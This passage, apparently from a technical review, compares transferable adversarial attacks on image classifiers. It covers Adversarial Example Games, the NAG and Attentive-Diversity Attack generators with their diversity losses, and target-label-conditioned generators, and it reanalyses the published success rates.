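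They tested it on five ImageNet networks and on five linear classifiers for the digits 0, 1 and 2, using 100 images for each set. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. The last column takes the accuracy of the most resistant classifier for each image and averages it over the images.

| Classifiers | Attack | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most resistant classifier |
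|---|---|---|---|
| Five ImageNet networks | Best single perturbation found | 16.2% | 36% |
| Five ImageNet networks | Mixture | 15.1% | 24.2% |
| Five linear digit classifiers | Best single perturbation | 12% | 30% |
| Five linear digit classifiers | Mixture | 13.4% | 16.8% |

The mixtures helped considerably in the worst case but hardly changed the average. For the linear classifiers, Perdomo and Singer could calculate the best single perturbation exactly, and the mixture was slightly worse on average, consistent with the limit. For the ImageNet networks, they could only approximate the best single perturbation, so the mixture's small average gain does not contradict the limit.

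A single perturbation fooled all five ImageNet networks on 64 of the 100 images, so the mixture could improve the guarantee only on the other 36. The test on linear classifiers was set up to favour mixing, because each classifier was trained on a different random quarter of the pixels.

The attacker had access to all these classifiers and could see which perturbations failed on which classifiers, but someone with a single surrogate can't see this. When Perdomo and Singer attacked the ImageNet networks one at a time and kept the best result, at least one of the five still gave the correct label on 99% of the images.

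### Adversarial Example Games

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, extend the worst-case argument from a short list of known models to a whole class of unseen ones. Their attacker cannot query the unseen model but knows a class F that contains it, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and has data similar to its training data. A generator g takes an image x, its true label y and a latent code z, and returns a perturbed image within the budget. A classifier f from the class trains at the same time to label the perturbed images correctly. The objective is

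max over g, min over f in F, of the average of L( f(g(x, y, z)), y )

where the average runs over images and codes. A perturbation that exploits a quirk of the current classifier soon stops working, because training changes the classifier's weights. In practice, Bose and colleagues add a multiple of the classifier's loss on clean images, since a real unseen model has to work on ordinary photographs. They report that the most effective attacks need this term.

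They prove that the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference under certain conditions, and that the game therefore has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve alone. At the equilibrium, the generator guarantees a certain average loss against every classifier in F. The conditions are that:

- the loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy is;
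- the distance that defines the perturbation budget is convex;
- the generator can represent any function that respects the budget;
- the class F is convex, so that averaging the outputs of any two of its classifiers gives another member of the class.

The proof uses the latent code z to meet its third condition, which is that the set of strategies open to the generator must be convex. This means that mixing two permitted generators must give another permitted generator. The code makes this possible by acting as a coin flip, so that the new generator follows the first generator for some values of z and the second for the rest.

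The fourth condition holds for the class of all possible classifiers and for linear classifiers on fixed features. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't satisfy it, since the average of two ResNet-18s is not generally a ResNet-18. Bose and colleagues argue that neural networks come close enough to satisfying it to make the equilibrium a sensible aim, but they don't prove the result for neural networks.

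The guarantee also applies only to the average loss, which does not translate directly into a share of wrong labels. It gets weaker as the class grows, because a larger class can contain classifiers that resist the attack better. An attacker who knows only that the unseen model is some kind of neural network therefore gets a weaker guarantee than one who knows the architecture.

The worst case does not always call for randomness either. For linear classifiers that separate two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w · x, Bose and colleagues find that the best generator is

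g*(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w*)

where w* is the weight vector of the best classifier in the game and has no zero entries. There is no z in the formula. Take w* = (2, −1), a budget of 0.1 and an image of class +1 with pixel values 0.5 and 0.4. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6. The generator changes the pixels to 0.4 and 0.5, which lowers the score to 0.3. Every other image of class +1 gets the same shift, and images of class −1 get the opposite one, so the two classes move towards each other. Bose and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of linear classifiers and do not expect a deterministic generator to reach the equilibrium in general.

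### Does the game produce better attacks?

In the experiments, z is a randomly drawn category rather than a vector of continuous random numbers. The generator encodes the image, calculates one probability for each class in the dataset and draws the category from those probabilities. A decoder then turns the encoded image, the category and the true label into a perturbation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so each image can have at most ten different perturbations. Bose and colleagues suggest that the category may act as a target for the attack, but they do not measure whether different categories lead to different wrong labels. The objective contains no diversity loss, and the generator can put almost all the probability on one category.

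The first experiment tested networks with the same architecture as the surrogate but different training data. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the generator and DIM both had an attack success rate of 89.5%. On CIFAR-10, the generator reached 87.0% and DIM 84.0%, while the momentum method reached only 56.8%. In another test, where the attacker had the full training data, the momentum method and DIM both reached 99.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% for the generator.

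The differences were larger when attacks transferred between architectures. Bose and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks of five architectures, using one pre-trained network at a time as the surrogate. The table shows the published attack success rates, averaged here over the other four architectures.

| Surrogate | Momentum method | DIM | Adversarial Example Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 66.9% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
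| DenseNet-121 | 59.5% | 65.9% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16 | 49.3% | 62.1% | 91.2% |

The generator also did better than gradient-based attacks on adversarially trained networks. On a ResNet-18 trained on perturbed images from several other networks, it succeeded 52.2% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the best gradient-based attack. On the public CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 21.6% and 17.2%, but that network already mislabels 12.9% of clean images.

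An appendix gives results for two versions of the generator, both with a Wide ResNet as the surrogate. One version fooled VGG-16 40.8% of the time and the other 86.2%, compared with 68.3% for DIM. Bose and colleagues do not explain what changed between the two versions. The attack's success evidently depends a lot on training details.

None of the experiments removes the latent code, so the results can't show how much it contributed, if anything. Measuring that would require comparing the generator with one trained against the same classifier without the code.

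The limit on single attempts applies here because these success rates are averages over models and draws, so at least one fixed code would have done as well as the random ones. Any contribution from the code must therefore have come through training. The gains also don't look like the worst-case effect that Perdomo and Singer measured. A benefit from mixing should appear mostly on the hardest models, but the improvement was general. The generator's lead over DIM was between 6 and 26 points on the most resistant architecture, depending on the surrogate, compared with 8 to 29 points on average. Averages by architecture could still hide a few very resistant networks.

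Another possible explanation is that the generator did well mainly because it learned against a robust classifier. Bose and colleagues also gave the opposing classifier adversarial training, and found that this consistently produced the most effective attacks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that perturbations made on a robust network transfer better than those made on an ordinary one, but that beyond some point more robustness reduces the effect.

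The evidence for that explanation is mixed. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and how well perturbations made on it transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. The two results are compatible if some robustness helps but more adds little. An experimenter would need to vary the classifier's training and the latent code independently to separate their effects.

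### What experiments should find

The possible benefits of random codes would show up in different measurements. The table compares a generator with random codes and a diversity loss to an otherwise identical one without either.

| How the codes help | Average success of one draw | Success of the best of several draws | One-draw success on the most resistant model | If the attacker fixes the code after training |
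|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search during training | Rises | Rises | Probably rises | The gain remains for at least one code |
| Several attempts | Need not change | Rises | Need not change | The gain disappears |
| Worst-case protection | Stays the same or falls slightly | May rise | Rises | The gain disappears |

Transfer is usually measured by the average success of one draw, which only a better search can raise. To separate the effect of randomness from that of variety, the experiment needs a third generator with random codes but no diversity loss. If variety improves the search, this generator should do worse than the one with both. If the two do equally well, the diversity loss is unnecessary.

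A test of several attempts has to record which draws fail on which models. If two generators have the same success rate per draw, the more varied one's failures should overlap less, so it should succeed more often within three or ten draws. A fixed list of equally varied perturbations should do just as well.

Testing the worst case requires attacking many unseen models and reporting the lowest success rate among them as well as the average. The gain from randomness should come mostly from images for which no single perturbation fools every model.

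None of these mechanisms requires the wrong labels to differ. The stronger version of Kim and colleagues' claim is that label diversity matters in itself. If so, it should still predict success among generators that disturb equally varied features and whose draws overlap equally in the models they fail on.

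## How does a generator turn a random code into varied perturbations?

A gradient-based attack starts a new search for every image. Ten steps of I-FGSM need ten gradient calculations on the surrogate, and nothing the attack finds on one image carries over to the next. A generator moves the search into training. It is a neural network g with weights φ that takes a latent code z, usually along with the image x, and returns a perturbation. The attacker adjusts the weights to raise the surrogate's loss, averaged over many images and codes:

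maximise over φ the average of L( s(x + g(x, z)), y )

After training, the attacker gets the perturbation for a new image from a single pass through g and no longer needs the surrogate.

Training still relies on the surrogate's gradients. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is

∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂φ

The first factor is the same pixel-by-pixel gradient that I-FGSM uses, and the second describes how the perturbed pixels change when the generator's weights change. Training a generator therefore also climbs the surrogate's loss, but all images share the weights, so a quirk that helps on only one image has little influence on the weights. Dong and colleagues suggest that a generator can learn structure shared by perturbations of different images.

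Sharing the weights can also weaken the attack, because one network of limited size has to produce perturbations for every image. When Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD and a distribution of perturbations fitted separately to each image both reduced its accuracy to 0%, while their two generators reduced it to 9.2% and 9.8%. On adversarially trained networks, the accuracies under all the attacks were within about 1.3 percentage points of each other.

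### Why a generator ignores its code

The objective above does not reward the generator for using z. As Dong and colleagues point out, expected loss alone favours a single perturbation per image. Several perturbations may be about equally good, as Mądry and colleagues found on small images. Switching between them would then neither improve nor worsen the objective, but the generator would have more to learn than if it produced only one.

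Researchers had already seen this problem in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a conditional GAN, the generator also receives an input, such as a sketch, and should turn it into different photographs for different codes. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that such generators often produce nearly the same photograph whatever the code. On three tasks, the perceptual distance between outputs for the same input averaged only 0.01 or 0.02. Adding an extra training term raised it to between 0.12 and 0.18. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) describes the same failure and also addresses it with an extra training term.

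Part of the explanation in image generation is the data, which usually contain only one photograph per sketch. Yang and colleagues also show how the collapse can reinforce itself. Suppose one weight update moves the output for a code z₁ a distance ε closer to some common output. (This ε is not the perturbation budget.) The same update moves the outputs for nearby codes in the same direction, and the affected region can extend to a radius of

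r = ε / (4m)

where m is, roughly, the smallest ratio of the difference in outputs to the difference in codes. If ε is 0.1 and m is 0.5, the radius is 0.05. If m is 0.01, it is 2.5, which can cover a large share of the codes. A generator that responds only weakly to its code can therefore lose most of its remaining variety in a single update.

A diversity loss counters this, but the attacker must choose whether to measure the difference between two codes' effects in the pixels, in the surrogate's internal features or in its predictions. NAG and the Attentive-Diversity Attack measure it in different places.

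### NAG: variety in the predictions

In NAG, Mopuri and colleagues give the generator a code of ten numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and its layers enlarge the code step by step into a colour pattern of 224 × 224 pixels. A final tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, and multiplying by 10 sets the perturbation budget at 10/255. Because the generator never receives the image, each code produces one universal perturbation. Codes of 50 or 100 numbers gave similar fooling rates, but the patterns looked less varied.

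The design is that of a GAN with the discriminator replaced by the classifier under attack, whose weights stay fixed. An ordinary discriminator learns from real examples, and there is no ready-made collection of good perturbations to show it. Mopuri and colleagues know only one property that the perturbations must have, which is that they fool the classifier. They express it as a fooling loss, which training lowers:

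L_f = −log(1 − q′)

Here q′ is the probability that the classifier assigns, after the perturbation, to the label it gave the clean image. The loss is 2.30 when q′ is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 1%. Like the fooling rate, the loss does not use the true label.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attacker who maximises it can keep making progress by pushing the correct label's probability from 1% to 0.01%, long after the prediction has changed. The fooling loss is almost flat at such low probabilities, so most of the gradient comes from images that do not yet fool the classifier. This leaves the generator some freedom to vary the outcome on the others.

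For the diversity loss, Mopuri and colleagues use a shuffled batch. In each training step they draw 32 or 64 images and the same number of codes, and add one perturbation to each image. They then shuffle the perturbations so that every image gets a different one. With three images, the first round might use perturbations 1, 2 and 3 and the second round perturbations 3, 1 and 2. The classifier now has two perturbed versions of each image, and any difference between its predictions must come from the perturbations. The diversity loss is

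L_d = −Σ d( f(xₙ + δₙ), f(xₙ + δₙ′) )

where the sum runs over the images, δₙ and δₙ′ are the two perturbations that image n received, and f gives the classifier's probabilities for all classes. The distance d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of probabilities are proportional and 1 when they have no class in common. The total loss is L_f + L_d, with equal weights.

The next table gives a worked example for one photograph of a teapot and a classifier with three classes. The probabilities are invented and are listed in the order teapot, vase, bucket. The fooling loss is for the first perturbation.

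| Effect of the two perturbations | Probabilities with the first | Probabilities with the second | Cosine distance | Fooling loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give "vase" | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One gives "vase", the other "bucket" | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |
| The first fails, the second gives "vase" | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.78 | 2.30 | 1.52 |

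A generator that ignores its code corresponds to the top row, since shuffling identical perturbations changes nothing. The other two rows have the same cosine distance, so the diversity loss is the same for two different wrong labels as for one success and one failure. Only the fooling loss penalises the failure. The two losses therefore conflict, and Mopuri and colleagues found that increasing the weight of one worsened performance on the other.

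NAG's training compares class probabilities, so it rewards label diversity on the surrogate almost directly. Mopuri and colleagues also tried measuring the difference at two of the classifier's convolutional layers. Fooling rates on VGG-F, the surrogate in this test, stayed within two percentage points of each other, and the researchers chose class probabilities because the resulting patterns looked more varied.

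They also checked how the perturbations depend on the code by generating perturbations at ten points on a straight line between two random codes. For GoogLeNet, circular patterns gradually changed into curtain-like ones and then into waves, while the fooling rate stayed high. This gradual change shows that the generator had not simply memorised a few separate patterns.

### The Attentive-Diversity Attack: variety in the features

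Kim and colleagues give their generator both the image and a code of 16 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image in stages and then rebuilds it at full size. Theirs has three blocks in each half. Before each compressing block, the generator copies the code to every spatial position and adds it to the block's input as extra channels. The code therefore enters the network at three points, but training could still shrink the weights on those channels to zero, so the architecture alone does not ensure that the code affects the output.

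The perturbed image is

x′ = Clip( x + ε · g(x, z) )

With their budget of 16, an output of 0.5 brightens a pixel by 8 steps. An output of −1.4 would darken it by 22.4 steps, so Clip reduces the change to 16. How a generator enforces the budget may also affect variety. Baytaş and Deb (2021) observed in *Robustness-via-Synthesis* that a tanh function like NAG's drove most of the values in their own generator to exactly −1 or 1. They considered this bad for diversity and switched to clipping.

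The training signal comes from an attention map based on Grad-CAM, a technique for showing which parts of an image a classifier's decision depends on. Kim and colleagues take the features F from the surrogate's last convolutional layer. These consist of many channels, each a small grid of numbers that responds to some kind of pattern. For channel k, they compute

wₖ = average over the grid of ∂(score of the true class)/∂Fₖ

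Aₖ = wₖ · Fₖ

The weight wₖ measures how much the channel matters for the true class. Multiplying the channel's value at each position by this weight gives the attention there, so a value of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give an attention of 2. The usual Grad-CAM heatmap adds all the weighted channels together, but Kim and colleagues keep them separate.

They then normalise each channel, because otherwise a few large channels would dominate. Suppose one channel has a magnitude of 40 and another has a magnitude of 2. Changing the first by 10% alters the map by 4, while erasing the second completely alters it by only 2. Once both channels have the same magnitude, erasing either one changes the map ten times as much as altering one by 10%. This encourages the generator to disturb many features.

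Three terms make up the objective, which training raises:

L_attn = ‖A(x′) − A(x)‖

L_div = ‖A(x′₁) − A(x′₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

L = L_cls + 10 · L_attn + 1000 · L_div

L_cls is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss on the perturbed image. The attention loss is the distance between the attention maps of the perturbed and clean images. For the diversity loss, the generator perturbs the same image with two codes, z₁ and z₂. The loss is the distance between the two perturbed images' attention maps, divided by the distance between the codes.

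The table compares three invented generators to show what the terms reward. In this example, the attention map has only two channels, one for a teapot's spout and one for its handle, with values of (1, 1) on the clean photograph. The two codes are (0, 0) and (3, 4), which are 5 apart. The attention loss is averaged over both codes, and the last column leaves out cross-entropy.

| Generator | Map with code 1 | Map with code 2 | Attention loss | Diversity loss | Weighted sum |
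|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code | (0, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | 1.28 | 0 | 12.8 |
| Hides the spout or the handle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 292.8 |
| Hides both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.28 | 289.9 |

For the generator that hides the spout or the handle, the distance between the maps is √2, or about 1.41, and dividing by 5 gives 0.28. If training used only the attention loss, the generator that ignores its code would score better, because it does the most damage to the map every time. Adding the diversity loss makes the generator that hides the spout or the handle score better instead.

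The bottom row has the same weakness as NAG's loss. A generator can get a high diversity loss by varying how strongly it attacks, even if one of its perturbations does nothing, so a high value does not by itself mean that the perturbations all work in different ways. In this example, the attention loss favours the generator that always hides something by only 3 points out of nearly 300, though cross-entropy would widen the gap.

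The two losses are on different scales, partly because the code distance in the denominator shrinks one of them, so the weights of 10 and 1,000 don't make variety a hundred times as important as disturbing the attention.

None of the three terms refers to a particular wrong label. Both attention maps in the diversity loss use the weights for the true class, so the loss rewards different ways of disturbing the evidence for "teapot", and any variety in the wrong labels is a by-product. NAG's loss instead rewards varied predictions, whichever features the perturbations disturb. Success for the Attentive-Diversity Attack would therefore support the claim about varied features more directly than the stronger claim about varied labels.

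The attention loss has its own justification. Kim and colleagues expect perturbations of object-related features to transfer because different classifiers rely on many of the same features. This reasoning could also apply to a generator with no latent code.

### Where the ratio comes from

The diversity loss adapts the remedy that Yang and colleagues proposed for conditional GANs. Seunghoon Hong is an author of both papers. The original term is the average, over pairs of codes, of

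min( ‖G(x, z₁) − G(x, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ )

where G(x, z) is the generated image. The cap τ keeps the ratio from exploding when two codes happen to lie very close together. Yang and colleagues leave it out when the generator's output is bounded, and Kim and colleagues' version has no cap.

Dividing by the distance between the codes makes the term measure how sensitive the generator is to its code. Yang and colleagues prove that the average ratio can't be larger than the average size of the generator's gradient with respect to its code, measured along the line between the two codes. Raising the ratio therefore forces the generator to respond to changes in the code, including small ones. A difference of 1.41 for codes that are 5 apart gives the same ratio as a difference of 0.14 for codes that are 0.5 apart.

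With 16 numbers per code, dividing by the distance between codes probably makes little practical difference. If each number comes from a standard Gaussian distribution, the distance between two random codes averages about 5.6, with a standard deviation of about 1. Very close pairs almost never occur, and dividing by a nearly constant number has much the same effect as choosing a smaller weight. In that respect, the loss is closer to NAG's, which doesn't divide, than you would expect from the formulas.

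Earlier work in image generation addressed this problem by adding an encoder, a second network that has to recover the code from the output, which is impossible if the generator ignores the code. The ratio needs no extra network, and in Yang and colleagues' comparison it also worked better with long codes. They scored image quality by the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, so lower scores are better. When the code grew from 8 to 256 numbers, the encoder-based method's score rose from 63 to 111, while the ratio-based method's rose only from 57 to 61.

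They also found that weighting diversity too heavily makes the images worse. Without the diversity term, the quality measure (lower is better) was 85. It improved to 57 with a weight of 8 but worsened to 191 with a weight of 20, although the outputs were slightly more varied than at 8. Kim and colleagues report a similar pattern for transfer, with an intermediate weight working best.

A sketch of a shoe corresponds to real shoes of many colours, so a generator has to produce many colours to match their distribution. An attacker has no such distribution to match and needs variety only if it makes the perturbations more effective.

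Yang and colleagues measured the difference in the generated images and, in an extension, in features. Kim and colleagues' main change was to measure it between attention maps. They also tried measuring it in pixels and features, but the attention-level loss did best.

### Varied perturbations for training robust classifiers

Generators built for defence also use random codes. Adversarial training usually relies on a single attack, and a classifier can learn to resist that attack without resisting others. In an extreme example from Dong and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against a one-step attack kept 79.9% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.1% under 20 steps of PGD. Training on more varied perturbations might close such gaps.

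In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang and colleagues (2019) use a recursive generator, which builds up the perturbation over several passes. According to Baytaş and Deb, the generator takes random noise, the image and the gradient of the classifier's loss as inputs, and a diversity loss makes its perturbations differ from one another. Jang and colleagues report that classifiers trained with the generator on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were more robust to a range of attacks.

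The advantage doesn't hold against every baseline. In the published results that Baytaş and Deb collected, the classifier trained with this generator kept 39.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step PGD attack, compared with 47.3% for one trained on ordinary PGD perturbations. The figures come from different papers, so differences in the networks or training may explain part of the gap.

Dong and colleagues represent the distribution of perturbations in three ways. The simplest fits a separate distribution to each image, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every pixel:

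δ = ε · tanh(μ + σ · r)

where r is a random number from a standard Gaussian distribution. With a budget of 8, a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a draw of r = 1 brightens the pixel by 5.3 steps and a draw of r = −1 by 1.6. The attacker learns μ and σ by gradient ascent on the classifier's loss plus the entropy term. This is slow, because each of the seven steps averages over five random draws.

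The second method trains a generator that takes the image and outputs μ and σ for every pixel. The third feeds the image and a random code into a generator that returns the perturbation directly, as in the Attentive-Diversity Attack. The entropy of this generator's outputs has no formula, so the third method maximises a lower bound on it instead.

They judged the trained classifiers by the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived every attack in their tests:

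| Perturbations during training | Accuracy on clean images | Share that survived every attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 48.3% |
| Separate distribution for each image | 86.9% | 50.6% |
| Generator that outputs means and deviations | 87.8% | 50.0% |
| Generator with a random code | 88.0% | 49.8% |

All three distributions improved robustness over PGD by 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points, but the most flexible one did not improve it the most. More weight on entropy generally helped, up to a point. Rewarding entropy also constrains the perturbations less than a loss on attention maps does, because independent noise in every pixel can raise entropy without changing how the perturbation affects the classifier.

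Training on varied perturbations does not guarantee robustness to every attack. Baytaş and Deb's generator turns a random vector into a perturbation without using the image, and they consider its perturbations diverse. The CIFAR-10 classifier they trained with it was 65.2% accurate under ten steps of PGD, compared with 47.3% for ordinary PGD training. Under 100 steps of the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack, it was 27.5% accurate, compared with 46.5% for PGD training.

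None of this is direct evidence about transfer. A defender wants training perturbations that cover as many of the classifier's weaknesses as possible, even those no other network shares, whereas an attacker facing an unseen model needs perturbations that exploit shared weaknesses.

### Asking for a wrong label directly

An attacker who wants varied wrong labels can also name them. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, describe a family of generators that take the image and a target label c in place of a random code. Training lowers the surrogate's cross-entropy for that label:

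minimise over φ the average of L( s(x + g(x, c)), c )

A generator of this kind must use its second input to keep its loss low. If it returned the same perturbation for eight different targets, the surrogate's single prediction could match at most one of them, and the loss for the other seven would stay high. The ordinary attack objective therefore enforces variety without a diversity loss or any comparison between pairs of perturbations.

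The generators differ in how they represent the label. C-GSP uses a list of zeros with a 1 at the target's position, which contains no information about what the class looks like. CGNC uses an embedding from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Liu, Peng and colleagues argue that both lose spatial detail. They pass the label through parts of the image generator Stable Diffusion to get a small two-dimensional representation of the class. A network then combines this with the image's features. During training they also blank out random blocks of the perturbation, so that the remaining parts have to fool the classifier without them.

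With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack produced the requested label on six other undefended ImageNet networks 62% to 78% of the time, averaged over eight targets. None of the gradient-based attacks in the comparison exceeded 7% on any of them. Replacing the two-dimensional representation with CLIP's lowered the success rate on all six networks by 2 to 8 percentage points.

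This qualifies the earlier finding that intended labels rarely transfer, which came from perturbations optimised on one image at a time. It also means an attacker can produce varied wrong labels on an unseen model without noise. If each of eight requested labels appears 62% to 78% of the time, eight requests for one image yield between 5 and 6 different wrong labels on average. If the attacker picked the target label at random, the attack would be stochastic, with the label serving as the code.

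These success rates count only cases where the model outputs the requested label, so they are not comparable with the untargeted rates of NAG or the Attentive-Diversity Attack. An experimenter could test whether label diversity helps by training one such generator on a single target label and another on many, then comparing how often their perturbations cause any wrong label on unseen models.

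## What did the experiments with the Attentive-Diversity Attack find?

Kim and colleagues tested the attack on five convolutional ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-v2 and VGG-16. The first four also served as surrogates. They trained the generator on 10,000 images from ImageNet's validation set for 100 passes in batches of eight, or 125,000 weight updates. The 1,000 test images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The perturbation budget was 16, and the five gradient-based baselines ran for ten steps of 1.6 each.

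The strongest baseline was the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), from *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021). FIA blanks out random pixels in 30 copies of an image, averages the gradients over the copies to find the internal features that support the true label, and perturbs the image to weaken those features.

Besides the success rate on each unseen model, Kim and colleagues report a combined rate. They pool the logits of the four unseen models and count a success if the class with the highest pooled score is wrong. Suppose that, for an image of a teapot, one model scores teapot, vase and bucket at 4, 5 and 0, and another scores them at 4, 0 and 5. Both models mislabel the image, but the average scores are 4, 2.5 and 2.5, so teapot has the highest pooled score and the attack doesn't count as a success. The combined rate therefore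 favours perturbations that push different models towards the same wrong label.

### The comparison with gradient-based attacks

The table gives success rates in per cent for FIA and the Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA). Figures in parentheses are for the surrogate itself.

| Surrogate | Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2 | VGG-16 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
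| Inception-v3 | FIA | (98.5) | 84.2 | 80.1 | 69.3 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| Inception-v3 | ADA | (96.1) | 88.9 | 82.9 | 82.4 | 95.2 | 85.3 |
| Inception-v4 | FIA | 83.3 | (95.0) | 78.5 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Inception-v4 | ADA | 85.2 | (97.7) | 67.6 | 79.0 | 89.5 | 79.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | FIA | 81.6 | 77.1 | (88.6) | 66.9 | 81.9 | 74.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | ADA | 82.5 | 89.4 | (93.0) | 80.7 | 89.4 | 85.9 |
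| ResNet-v2 | FIA | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.5 | (99.9) | 82.9 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-v2 | ADA | 79.7 | 90.9 | 71.9 | (94.0) | 93.1 | 80.6 |

Averaged over the four surrogates, the combined rate was 82.8% for ADA. Among the baselines, it was 76.2% for FIA, 66.9% for VMI-FGSM, 65.1% for DIM, 61.4% for TAP and 43.0% for MI-FGSM. Kim and colleagues put ADA's average lead over FIA at 6.4 points, but the difference calculated from their table is 6.6.

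ADA beat FIA in 13 of the 16 pairs of surrogate and unseen model, and its average lead across all pairs was 5.3 points. Its worst result was on Inception-ResNet-v2 with Inception-v4 as the surrogate, where it succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 78.5% for FIA and about 70% each for VMI-FGSM and TAP. Because of that one result, FIA has a slightly higher average than ADA over the four unseen models for this surrogate (80.4% against 80.3%). Kim and colleagues still rank their attack first, which is correct only if the combined rate counts towards the average.

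ADA's lead depends heavily on the model being attacked. On Inception-v4, ResNet-v2 and VGG-16, ADA won all ten comparisons, by 9.4 points on average. On Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, it won three of six comparisons and trailed by 1.6 points on average.

Kim and colleagues argue that ADA's lead grows as the unseen model becomes less like the surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the lead is 4.7 points on the similar Inception-v4 and 9.6 on VGG-16. The results with other surrogates fit this pattern less well. With Inception-ResNet-v2, the lead is larger on Inception-v4 (12.3 points) than on VGG-16 (7.5). With ResNet-v2, it is 14.2 points on Inception-v4, but ADA falls behind on the other two Inception models.

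They also take ADA's lower success on the surrogates as a sign that it overfits less. ADA has lower success than FIA on Inception-v3 and ResNet-v2, but higher success on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2 when those are the surrogates. Its largest combined lead, 11.1 points, comes with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, so there it is simply the stronger attack on both the surrogate and the unseen models.

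### How secure is the lead?

Kim and colleagues' version of FIA seems to work as it should. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled Inception-v4 84.2% of the time and Inception-ResNet-v2 80.1% of the time. Wang, Guo and colleagues reported 83.5% and 80.6% with the same budget and number of steps. The figures for VGG-16 are further apart (85.6% and 71.4%), perhaps because the two groups used different copies of the network.

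The comparison leaves out a stronger version of FIA, though. Wang, Guo and colleagues also combined it with DIM and with a method that moves any part of a pixel's change that would exceed the budget to neighbouring pixels. The table shows their published results alongside ADA's.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | FIA combined with the two methods | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | 87.8% | 88.9% |
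| Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Inception-v4 | 79.7% | 89.4% |

The figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, ADA probably would not have outperformed this version in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Five of the 16 differences in the main table are also small enough to be due to chance. With 1,000 images and success rates near 80%, the choice of images alone could shift the difference between two attacks by up to about 3.5 points either way, and these five differences are smaller than that. This estimate is cautious because both attacks used the same images.

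Retraining the generator could add more variation, since its final weights depend on random starting values and random codes. Kim and colleagues report one figure for each pair and don't report how much it varies over repeated runs. The variation can be large for this kind of attack, as the two versions of Bose and colleagues' generator showed.

Even if ADA reliably beat FIA, variety might not be the reason, because the two attacks differ in other ways. FIA works on each image separately, using about 40 gradient calculations (30 for the masked copies and ten for the steps), while ADA uses a generator already trained on 10,000 other images. ADA also attacks the surrogate's last convolutional layer, while FIA attacks a middle one. At least three of the baselines use random numbers, as ADA does, but none is a generator, so the main table cannot separate the effect of the diversity loss from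 the effect of training a network to attack.

### Adversarially trained models

An appendix reports tests of the attacks on two adversarially trained classifiers, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. The second classifier was trained on perturbed images generated using several other networks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Combined | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
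|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | 46.2 | 62.3 | 38.7 |
| FIA | 41.6 | 63.5 | 34.4 |
| VMI-FGSM | 37.8 | 48.1 | 38.1 |
| TAP | 28.0 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| DIM | 23.2 | 35.6 | 22.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 15.4 | 28.3 | 13.9 |

ADA has the highest combined rate, 4.6 points above FIA. FIA is 1.2 points ahead on the first classifier, although Kim and colleagues describe ADA's success as the highest of all the methods. On the second, ADA leads VMI-FGSM by 0.6 points, or about six images.

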